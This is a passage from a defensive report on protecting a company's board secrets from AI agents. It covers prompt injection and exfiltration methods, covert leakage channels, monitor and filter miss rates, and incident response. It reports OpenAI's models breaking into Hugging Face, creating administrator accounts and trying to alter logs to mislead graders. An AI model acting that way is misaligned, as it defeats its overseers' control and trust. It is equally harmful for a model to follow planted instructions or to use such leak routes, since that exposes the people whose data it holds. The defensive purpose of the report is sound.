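readers(result) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

trust(result) = trusted if *x* and *y* are both trusted, otherwise untrusted

The first line is the cautious rule for summaries from the section on access control, but here the software applies it to everything the agent handles. Under a strict policy, the agent may send a message only if

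recipients ⊆ readers(message), and no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it or the choice of recipients

The symbol ⊆ means that every recipient is among the permitted readers.

Suppose all the directors may read a forecast, but only the finance director and the head of research may read a file on the cost of the new coating. The board agent uses both in one note. The finance director is the only person allowed to read both sources, so the note may go to nobody else.

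| Recipient of the note | What led to the message | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | The finance director's request | Allowed |
| Another director | The finance director's request | Blocked, because this director may not read the cost file |
| Head of research | The finance director's request | Blocked, because the head of research may not read the forecast |
| Finance director | Instructions in an outsider's email | Blocked, because untrusted text influenced the decision |
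| A stranger | Instructions in an outsider's email | Blocked for both reasons |

Some systems require only one of the two conditions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a sample policy that allows a chat message if the decision to send it was trusted or if everyone in the channel may read the content, and otherwise asks a person. Under this policy, the finance director could share the note with another director just by asking the agent to send it. Planted text still couldn't make the agent send the note to a stranger. But if the agent chose the wrong recipient while handling a trusted request, the policy would let the message through. In the tests described earlier, agents often disclosed secrets without any attacker, so requiring both conditions seems better for the acquisition file.

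FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context window by replacing it with the name of a variable. The planner can open the variable, but FIDES then treats everything the planner does afterwards as influenced by untrusted text. The planner can also have the reader answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether the bank has accepted the loan terms. Planted text could change the answer from "no" to "yes", but a one-word answer can't contain a new instruction. A company might therefore let the agent act on such answers but not on whole paragraphs.

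### What these systems stop and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. They found 152 genuinely successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. The next table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
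|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Banking and Slack suffered most. In more than 40% of their tasks, the agent has to read some data before it can choose its next step, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. The same is true of only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. The poor travel result came largely from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

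Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked all 588 attacks in the runs that finished, while 5 of 622 succeeded when the policies were off. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo.

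These results may make the policies look less worthwhile than they are. The planner and reader stopped nearly every attack without them, but the test was fairly easy for that design. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or a file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

Data injection, which disguises false data as trusted records, was a much harder test. Choi and colleagues tried their 108 attacks on CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and 25.0% succeeded against the planner and reader alone. Adding CaMeL's normal policies reduced this only to 23.1%, because a bug removed the labels from values that the reader extracted. A strict setting, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the program's choices, stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for an agent without these defences.

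A perfect benchmark score is weaker evidence than it appears. Garby and colleagues calculate that blocking all 141 attacks across 47 combinations of task and attack is statistically compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%. A stronger reason to trust these systems is that their rules work without having to recognise an attack, provided the software and labels are correct.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the loss of usefulness should be judged against an agent that has to ask a person before every consequential action. With o3-mini, such an agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing approval, while FIDES completed 50.1%.

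Kolluri and colleagues also improved on FIDES with a system called Prudentia, which tells the planner the policies and labels so it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks unattended with o3-mini. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 across the benchmark), though it completed slightly fewer tasks overall. Some of the reduction comes from letting a person approve a source instead of each action. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once.

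### Hidden channels

Labels follow data from one variable to another, but a program can also reveal a secret through which steps it runs. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL. In a simplified example, a plan sets a flag to "high" and changes it to "low" only if the secret maximum bid is below $60 million. Otherwise, the change never runs, so CaMeL never labels the flag as secret. The plan can then send an outsider an email that depends on the flag. This leak is less alarming than an ordinary injection because outsiders can't write the plan and would have to wait for a planner to produce this pattern by itself.

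Another leak comes from CaMeL's retries. Whether a policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret, but the loop that starts the next attempt doesn't track this dependence. Repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

Costa and colleagues accept a similar limit in FIDES. The system controls direct flows of data, but someone who can see the order of an agent's tool calls may still learn something about the secret data, and their model doesn't cover the timing of those calls. Preventing all such leaks would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

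A few signals can be enough. If each one answers a yes-or-no question, the number an attacker needs is

signals = log<sub>2</sub>(number of possible values), rounded up

Suppose a rival knows that Tarnbrook's maximum bid is between $50 million and $70 million, in steps of $100,000. That leaves 201 possible values, so eight yes-or-no signals would identify the bid. The rival would need to make the agent's visible actions depend on the bid, which is much harder than reading a number from an email. Still, an agent that handles such a small and valuable secret should take as few actions that outsiders can see as possible.

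Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that avoids the two leaks in CaMeL. It tries out its plan on simulated data until the plan works and only then runs it on real data, so the retries never involve real secrets. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that the underlying software tracks labels correctly. With its policies on, Randori completed 64.6% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

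Both successful attacks involved a task in which the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Randori's planner can declare in advance that it will trust a particular source, and the proof can't show whether that trust is justified. Without this option, the attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks.

CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a map of its possible steps, then use software to search for any path that breaks a rule. For example, Tarnbrook could require that no plan contact an outside address after opening the acquisition file. If the software finds such a path, it returns it so that the planner can write a different plan. The map treats loops conservatively by design, so the software may reject some safe plans.

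### Labels that get lost between agents

Protecting each agent separately doesn't necessarily protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected a coordinating agent to a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database also contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

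The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The notification agent messaged Julie and also emailed the data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off CaMeL's policies for this test, but the policies might not have helped, because the summary arrived in the request without its tags.

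Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags attached to the data. On a benchmark they built for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is tiny on average, so the best argument for multi-CaMeL is the attack it was built to prevent. Multi-CaMeL made agents less useful, but only modestly with the strongest models. Tarnbrook would need something similar before its board agent could safely quote an outsider's letter in a request to the research agent.

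Labels can also disappear between requests. *SPA* (2026) keeps them attached to stored results, so the same restrictions apply to an agent's later work. If the research agent saved a false address for the merger lawyers, the address would still be labeled untrusted when the board agent found it a month later.

Agents that operate software through the screen are harder to protect because they have to find where to click in an image that may contain hostile content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the planner and reader to such agents, but a fake cookie banner and an attack that altered pixels both got past the extra checks.

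### Wrong labels

Someone has to supply the first labels. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, though its contents may have spread more widely. Most of Tarnbrook's old files would have no trust label. If the company marked them all as untrusted, its agents could do very little with them, but marking them all as trusted would include any that outsiders had written.

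Microsoft has begun to put labels into its products. In May 2026, it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's connector can also label its results, marking content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This is a sensible starting point, but if an employee copied a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the connector would label the report as trusted. Support in GitHub's command-line agent is still experimental and doesn't yet cover every tool.

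### Sandboxes and outbound limits

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an agent's code can use only the files and connections provided. If a planted paper makes Tarnbrook's research agent run hostile code, a sandbox can keep that code away from stored passwords and the rest of the company's network. Meta recommends running a web-browsing agent in a sandbox with no saved logins. But a sandbox doesn't protect the data inside it from an agent that can send messages. It also takes work to maintain, because someone has to add every data set and tool the agent needs.

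Sandboxes fail when misconfigured, as happened in the Claude tests described earlier. Before Tarnbrook puts the coating recipe in a sandbox, it should test the sandbox by trying to reach an outside address from inside it.

An outbound allowlist blocks connections to any address the company hasn't approved. For example, it would stop the finance director's computer from loading an image from a stranger's server. It works less well when outsiders can also use an approved address, as in EchoLeak and the attack on Claude Cowork. Where possible, the list should specify approved accounts and actions as well as addresses.

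Even a request to a harmless site can carry a secret in the address. Meta suggests that an AI travel agent should open only links returned by a trusted source, not addresses it has written itself. Blocking web requests may still leave other routes open, such as the DNS lookups that computers use to find a site's numerical address. An attacker who controls a domain can read data hidden in lookups for it, so the company has to restrict these lookups too.

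The allowlist has to apply wherever the agent's requests originate, which in ShadowLeak was the vendor's servers. If Tarnbrook rents an agent that sends requests from the vendor's servers, it depends on the vendor to offer and enforce the restrictions.

Allowlists also cause delays when staff need a new site. The research agent could avoid many of these delays by using internal copies of approved software and published papers instead of contacting the open internet, but any hostile text in the papers would still reach it.

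Limiting the inputs to each tool offers some protection and burdens the agent less than CaMeL does. Choi and colleagues found that Progent, a system that enforces these limits, reduced the success rate of data injection from 49.1% to 22.2%, while the agent still completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks. The limits are useful as an extra layer but too weak to be the only protection for the maximum bid.

### Separate agents for separate secrets

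Tarnbrook could use one agent for the acquisition papers, another for the coating recipe and a third for everything else. Each would need its own account, memory and document index, and none could message the others. A stranger who fooled the acquisition agent would then learn nothing about the recipe.

With the invented figures used earlier, a single agent that holds everything has an expected loss of $1 million a year. Splitting the files among three agents, each with the same 1% chance of being compromised, leaves the total unchanged:

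1% × $40 million + 1% × $50 million + 1% × $10 million = $1 million

But the most that Tarnbrook can lose through a single compromised agent falls from $100 million to $50 million. The expected loss also falls if separation makes some agents harder to attack. For instance, the recipe agent doesn't need to read outsiders' emails. If blocking those emails lowered its chance of compromise to 0.1%, the total expected loss would be $550,000.

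The agents probably run on the same model, so an attack that works on one may work on another. Separation also creates work for people. When a board paper needs a paragraph about the coating, the head of research has to write or approve it and pass it to the finance director, who adds it to the draft.

### Where the model runs

Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't see what the agent sends to its model or what the model returns. But the agent has to send the text of the acquisition paper to whichever computer runs the model, and labels don't protect the text from the people who control that computer.

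| Where the model runs | Who else might reach the text | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI provider's service | The provider, within the limits of its contract, and anyone who breaks into its systems | Little control over storage and logs |
| A private area of a commercial cloud | The cloud company, and possibly the model's developer, depending on the contract | More setup and sometimes fewer models |
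| The company's own hardware | Its own administrators, and anyone who breaks into its network | Expensive equipment, specialist staff and mostly open-weight models |
| Confidential computing | In principle, nobody outside the protected part of the machine | Fewer services, extra checks and some loss of speed |

Confidential computing uses a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even the machine's operator can't normally read the data. Before Tarnbrook sends a document, the processor signs a report of which software is running, and Tarnbrook's own software checks that report. Tarnbrook still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved software, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors.

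None of these choices stops prompt injection. An agent running on Tarnbrook's own servers can still email the maximum bid to a stranger if it has an email tool and the model follows planted instructions. Moving the model could increase the danger if the company has to accept a weaker one. In Cyberhaven's test, agents on open-weight models published confidential information more often than agents on other models, though the test covered only five models, too few to show that open-weight models are always worse.

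For a company like Tarnbrook, a leak by its own agent is probably more likely than an AI provider reading its board papers. Such a company should therefore limit the agent's outside connections before it buys hardware to run the model locally. Running the model locally makes more sense for a company that competes with the provider, can't legally send its data elsewhere, or expects a government to demand the data from the provider.

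### Tasks that need both secrets and the open web

Some tasks don't fit any of these designs well. Writing the acquisition paper requires public information about the competitor, documents from its lawyers and the maximum bid. An agent that has access to both the bid and web search might reveal the bid in a query, even without an attacker.

Tarnbrook can avoid much of this danger by doing the work in a fixed order. An agent without access to the deal files first collects public reports on ten companies in the industry, so that its searches don't single out the competitor. It saves the reports in a folder, then loses its web connection. A second agent, with no outside connection, then opens the folder and the deal files. Its planner works with the bid, while a reader extracts the figures the planner needs from the reports and the lawyers' documents. The finance director receives the draft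 as plain text.

If the second agent needs another public fact, it can't search for it. It has to leave a question in the draft, and the finance director decides whether to send the question to the first agent. This is slower than letting one agent do everything, and if a paper has many such gaps, writing it by hand might be faster.

A false figure in the lawyers' documents can also reach the draft, because a label records where a figure came from but not whether it is true. The draft should show the source of each figure so the finance director knows which ones to check.

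Eventually, Tarnbrook has to send the competitor an offer. The offer depends on the secret maximum, which the recipients aren't allowed to know, so a strict policy will always block it. The finance director therefore has to approve the exact text and the recipient.

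## Detecting an attack and cutting off an agent

The finance director might approve the wrong text, or a label or permission might be wrong. If a secret gets out, Tarnbrook has to notice the leak and stop the agent before it discloses more.

### Why a misled agent looks normal

A misled board agent can be harder to spot than a thief who logs in with a stolen password from an unfamiliar place in the middle of the night, because the agent uses its usual server and its own valid credential, and opens files that it often opens for good reasons. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat, because the agent can take data with its legitimate access while seeming to work normally. When the stranger's hidden paragraph led the board agent to the maximum bid, the agent searched an index, opened a file and wrote a note, all of which it does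 every day. The order was suspicious, because the agent read a stranger's text and then opened a deal file that it didn't need for a note about a timetable.

Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took at least 17,600 actions in four and a half days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they took 7,677 of these in a single day, or one every 11 seconds. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each would have needed 64 hours to review that day's actions.

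### What to record

An investigator needs to know who requested a task, what the agent retrieved, which text was in the context window before each action, and what data left the company. Commercial products already record much of this. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot includes the user, the agent and its version, and every file or email that Copilot accessed, with its sensitivity label. It also records whether a policy blocked access and whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in a particular file.

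Suppose a rival bidder seems to know Tarnbrook's maximum bid. The investigator searches the records of outgoing traffic for the number and finds it in a web address. The other records then supply the rest:

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Harness | The finance director asks for a note on the June timetable |
| 10:02 | Retrieval software | The search returns six passages, one of them from a stranger's attachment |
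| 10:03 | File store | The agent opens the valuation in the deal files |
| 10:04 | Harness | The agent saves a note that contains an image address |
| 10:09 | Company network | The finance director's computer requests the image from an unknown server |

The investigator reads the table from the bottom up, tracing the image address to the note and the note to the task. The stranger's passage was the only outside text in the context window when the agent opened the valuation, so it is the likely cause. The order of events doesn't prove this, but the investigator can test it by rerunning the task several times in a sandbox, with and without the passage. The next step is to find every other task that retrieved the passage.

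The harness and the connected systems should write these records, because a misled model may give a false account of its work. The Australian Signals Directorate advises giving agents no write access to logs and holding any deletion request until a person has reviewed it. This precaution is sensible, since OpenAI found that the models involved in the Hugging Face incident had sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to mislead automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors used.

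Microsoft keeps audit logs for 180 days by default, but the flaw in McKinsey's Lilli may have been open for more than two years, so Tarnbrook should keep the records for its most secret files longer. A full record also contains the secrets, so anyone who can read the board agent's log can read the maximum bid. The log should have the same restrictions as the deal files.

### Data-loss filters

Companies have long used data-loss filters, which scan outgoing messages and files for confidential material. A simple filter looks for patterns, such as the format of a bank account number, a project's code name or a sentence copied from a protected document. This works well for material with a fixed form but badly for an agent's writing, because language models routinely rephrase what they read. If the deal file contains the sentence "The board authorises a maximum offer of $60 million" and the agent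 writes that Tarnbrook "would stop at about sixty", the filter finds no matching words. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) points out that secrets in an agent are harder to track because they pass through natural language instead of typed program variables. Encoding causes a similar problem. At Hugging Face, a plain scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic.

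A filter can instead use a second model to judge what an action would do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for its coding agent. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the outside text the agent has read, which might contain an injection. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. On 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17%, mostly because it took something the user had said as permission.

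Even a low false-alarm rate creates work when leaks are rare. If one in 10,000 of the board agent's actions were a leak, these rates would produce about 40 false alarms for each leak caught. Checking the destination can help separate leaks from false alarms, since a report that is harmless on an internal drive may be disastrous on a public site. Anthropic's check once stopped an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and was about to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

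### Decoys and reading limits

A decoy is a file, account or credential that has no legitimate use, so any use of it should raise an alarm. Tarnbrook could create a fake valuation spreadsheet and put it somewhere no legitimate task would take the agent. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) extends the idea to tools by adding fake ones, such as an administrator's console, to the list the agent sees.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys against AI attackers in a small laboratory system. In the first test, the attacker ignored every decoy because it had already found a real key that the system exposed by mistake. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model. It stole the records in all 20 sessions where the real key was exposed and in none of the 20 where Ghifiardi had removed it. In the last 20, a decoy replaced the real key. The attacker again stole nothing, and the system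 detected it and cut it off in 19 sessions. Removing the real key was therefore enough to prevent the theft, and adding the decoy allowed the system to detect the attacker.

The models were small, with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, and stronger ones may behave differently. In a later test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy, used it instead and lost its access. Tarnbrook's board agent could make a similar mistake, because an honest search about the acquisition would return a convincing false valuation. The company should therefore leave decoys out of the search index. An alarm should lead to a temporary suspension, like Ghifiardi's 15 minutes, until someone has looked at it.

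Limits on how many files an agent can read catch bulk theft. If the agent usually needs about 20 files for a cash-flow paper, Tarnbrook could suspend it when it opens more than 40 in an hour. An agent that stayed at 40 an hour would need nearly seven months to copy all 200,000 files. A monthly limit would help catch this slower copying. Neither limit protects the maximum bid, which is one number in one file.

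### Checking that the system prompt is intact

Data-loss filters and reading limits don't catch a change to the system prompt, such as the altered discount rate in the earlier valuation example. Tarnbrook can detect the change by keeping every version of the system prompt, along with who wrote it, who approved it and when. Software computes a hash of the approved version, which is a short string that changes if even one character of the text does. Before each session, the harness computes the hash again:

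hash(prompt in use) = hash(approved prompt)

If the hash of an agent's prompt differs from the approved hash, the agent doesn't start, and an administrator restores the approved version. The approved hash has to be stored in a separate system, because an intruder who could edit both the prompt and the hash would pass the check. The same check should cover tool descriptions and settings. It doesn't detect flaws in the approved prompt or hostile text that the agent reads later.

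Companies should also find out which changes to their agents are logged. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) found that Microsoft's log of administrators' changes covered only agents built with Copilot Studio, one of its tools.

### When human approval helps

Approval requests often show too little for anyone to judge them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks fine unless the user knows what went into the report.

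Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
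| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is less certain, since the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Their task was also easier than that of most office workers, who see far fewer unsafe requests and have other work to do.

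Before approving the emailed offer to the competitor, the finance director should see the exact text, the recipient's verified address, the files used to write the text and the rule that the maximum bid must stay secret. The screen should also show that sending the email can't be undone. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, faced permission prompts that gave little indication of whether an action could be undone.

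People pay less attention to permission requests when they get many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a controlled study, a research company replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

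Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a finance director would. The decline within sessions is still good evidence of fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar problem in 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval.

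Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections were probably about taste, but people seem to examine a request more closely when it is rare and covers something they care about. Tarnbrook could let an automated check handle routine actions and ask the finance director only about messages that leave the company or use the acquisition file. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to important systems. Tarnbrook has to decide in advance which actions need approval, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises, because an agent that decides this itself may not ask.

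### What to do after an alarm

The order of the response matters, because each step can destroy something that a later one needs or leave the attacker a way back.

1. **Revoke the tokens.** The authorisation server cancels the agent's tokens and those of every agent it delegated work to. Some systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has cancelled it, so administrators may have to block the account there as well. If an attacker could have read the keys that issue tokens, the company must replace those too.
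2. **Stop the agents.** The harness ends the agent's session, its helpers' sessions and any scheduled tasks they created. When OpenAI responded to the July incident, its staff shut down six workloads and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Administrators copy the logs, the context windows, the agent's memory and the system prompt to storage that no agent can change. They also suspend automatic deletion.
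4. **Clean the memory and document stores.** Staff remove the planted text from the mailbox, the search index and the agents' memories, along with any summaries based on it. They restore the approved prompt before restarting anything.
5. **Work out what the agent read.** The investigator lists what the agent opened, what it sent and who could have received it. If the logs can't show whether a file left the company, its owner should assume that it did.

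OpenAI's experience shows why steps 1 and 4 have to be thorough. On 19 July, agents running on another model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to issue themselves new administrator credentials.

Doing the last step by hand can take days. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. A company that might need such a model should choose and test it before an incident.

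### How fast the response has to be

Intruders can do serious damage within hours. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* relays a case from the security company Sysdig in which an AI-led attack exploited a software flaw and stole a database in under an hour. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents started on one machine and gained administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

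Defenders have often been much slower. OpenAI's agents began attacking its own systems on 9 July, but the alert that started its investigation came on 19 July. On 17 July, still unaware that its own models were responsible, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI began containing the damage within a day of the alert and reported that the models involved were shut down by 23 July, except for one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. Hugging Face's security tools also produced warnings during the attack, but according to noze, nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

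Automatic responses can be much faster. In Ghifiardi's tests, the system refused an attacker's request within 303 milliseconds of the start of a decoy login, while another client kept working normally. In a separate test, three agents lost access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving a decoy key.

At one action every 11 seconds, an agent can take about five actions in 59 seconds, 80 in a quarter of an hour and almost 4,000 in a 12-hour night. Tarnbrook should therefore let software suspend the agent immediately and have a person decide whether to restore it. A false alarm might delay a paper on the evening before a board meeting, but that would do much less harm than leaving a compromised agent running until morning. Five actions are still enough to find the maximum bid and send it to someone, so even a one-minute response may come too late to keep the bid secret.

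## Protecting board materials

Most of the protection for board papers has to be in place before an agent opens them, because a secret can leak faster than anyone can respond. Agents can now help at every stage from first draft to archive, and each stage gives an attacker a different opportunity.

### From first draft to archive

| Stage | What an agent may do | Likely attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting figures | Read the finance, contract and personnel systems | A false figure in an outsider's invoice or report |
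| Drafting | Combine the figures with legal advice and outside documents | Planted text that makes the agent put a secret in a link |
| Distribution | Send the board book to the directors | A false record of a director's new email address |
| Directors' preparation | Summarise papers and suggest questions | A break-in to a director's account |
| Transcription | Record the meeting and turn speech into text | A break-in at the company that supplies the recording software |
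| Minutes | Write a draft from the transcript | Text in the meeting chat or a guest's slides that changes what the draft records |
| Archive | Search past papers and minutes | A stolen credential that opens years of papers at once |

Software vendors are connecting these stages. CPA Practice Advisor's *Diligent Debuts AI Board Member, Agentic GRC Workforce at Elevate 2026* describes a network of agents from Diligent, a board software vendor. The network links finance and personnel systems to board reporting, so updates reach the board without manual re-entry. Diligent says people approve every decision, but automating the re-entry removes a step where someone might have noticed an unusual figure.

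Distribution is the easiest stage to protect, because the agent can be limited to sending the board book to a fixed list of directors that it cannot add to.

Transcription is harder to secure because it creates new confidential records. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Digital Boardroom Governance* points out that one virtual meeting may produce recordings, transcripts, chat histories, AI summaries and several versions of the papers, all of which need protection. Cathedral said the material its agents could reach at Anthropic included meeting transcripts. Recordings also capture directors' voices, and JD Supra's *AI Notetakers in the Boardroom* warns that losing control of voice data could compromise systems that identify people by their speech.

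### Information that can move a share price

Many board papers contain inside information. Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, and Britain's version of it, this means precise information that isn't public and would probably have a significant effect on a company's share price if it were. People with inside information may not trade on it, and may pass it on only in the normal course of their work. The company has to keep a list of those who have access. An agent that handles board papers makes this list harder to keep accurate, because anyone who can read the agent's logs or index may have access too.

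A company normally has to publish inside information as soon as possible. It may delay for a legitimate reason, such as a negotiation, but only while it can keep the information confidential. In June 2026, the EU rules stopped requiring companies to announce the intermediate steps of a long process such as a merger, but a leak can still force an announcement.

In the United States, Regulation FD applies when a listed company reveals important unpublished information to investors or market professionals who have no duty to keep it confidential. After an accidental disclosure, the company must publish the information promptly, generally within 24 hours or before the next day's trading, whichever is later. If Tarnbrook is subject to this rule and its board agent emails the deal paper to an investor by mistake, the company might have to announce the talks before agreeing a price.

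An agent that revealed the talks but withheld the maximum bid would still give a thief enough information to trade on. Suppose the stock market values the competitor at $45 million and Tarnbrook is about to offer $60 million. Shares bought for $300,000 before the announcement would be worth about $400,000 if their price rose to the offer.

### What a court can demand

In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant records, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. In its 2026 guidance for directors, the law firm Skadden warns that conversations with a chatbot generally have no attorney-client privilege, even if the subject is legal and the vendor promises confidentiality. Companies would probably also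 have to hand over recordings, transcripts and AI-drafted minutes.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that about 31 documents recording an executive's exchanges with Claude weren't privileged (Rakoff, 2026). The executive, the target of a fraud investigation, had used Claude to outline his defence. Rakoff's reasons were that Claude isn't a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on the conversations and disclose them to others, and the executive's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. Rakoff added that the executive had waived any privilege in his lawyers' information by sharing it with Claude. A Tarnbrook director who pasted the merger lawyers' advice into a private account could therefore lose the protection for the advice itself.

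Other courts, in Michigan and Colorado, have been more protective, applying work-product protection to people who used AI while representing themselves, according to the law firm Cahill (2026). A director with a company lawyer is in a different position. Rakoff left open whether the result would change if a lawyer had directed the use of AI. A privilege claim might also be stronger for a company account with strict confidentiality terms than for a consumer one. Cahill notes that courts haven't squarely decided whether an AI notetaker in a meeting with lawyers destroys privilege.

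An executive's conversations with a chatbot have already hurt his company in court. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) describes a Delaware case involving Krafton, a games company that had bought a studio and agreed to pay up to $250 million more depending on the studio's performance, an arrangement called an earnout. Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying. According to Skadden, the court quoted the exchanges as evidence of his motive. DarrowEverett's *From Chatbot to Chancery* reports that he admitted at trial to deleting some of the relevant logs.

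In August 2026, the same Delaware court had both official minutes and AI transcripts of Empery Digital's board meetings. An investor was suing the company, whose board had rejected the investor's candidates for director. The opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane* (2026), discusses an earlier measure to discourage anyone from acquiring 12.5% or more of the company. The minutes recorded that the measure would protect shareholders, but in the transcript the chairman called it "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position".

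The investor won the dispute over the candidates. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) explains that the transcripts didn't decide the case, but the court cited them when it assessed the board's motives. Nothing in the opinion suggests that either side challenged their accuracy. Shareholders may well benefit when a court can see what directors said. But a full transcript preserves jokes, half-formed ideas and confidential plans, and directors who expect others to read it may speak less freely.

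Deleting transcripts promptly leaves less for a thief to steal. Skadden considers routine deletion defensible in normal circumstances, but a company has to keep relevant records once a lawsuit is likely. Deleting a chat may not remove the vendor's copy. According to a Fortune article sponsored by the board-software company OnBoard, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

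Skadden's advice on AI tools that record board meetings or generate minutes has softened as the tools have spread. In 2025, the law firm told directors not to use them. In 2026, it still called their use risky, but advised boards to decide which parts of a meeting to transcribe and to set rules for reviewing, keeping and deleting the transcripts.

### How directors use AI now

Surveys consistently show that many directors use AI, though most of the sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) had 531 respondents, including some from non-profit organisations, and found that 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months. ChatGPT was the most common tool, used by 58% of respondents, followed by Microsoft Copilot at 53%.

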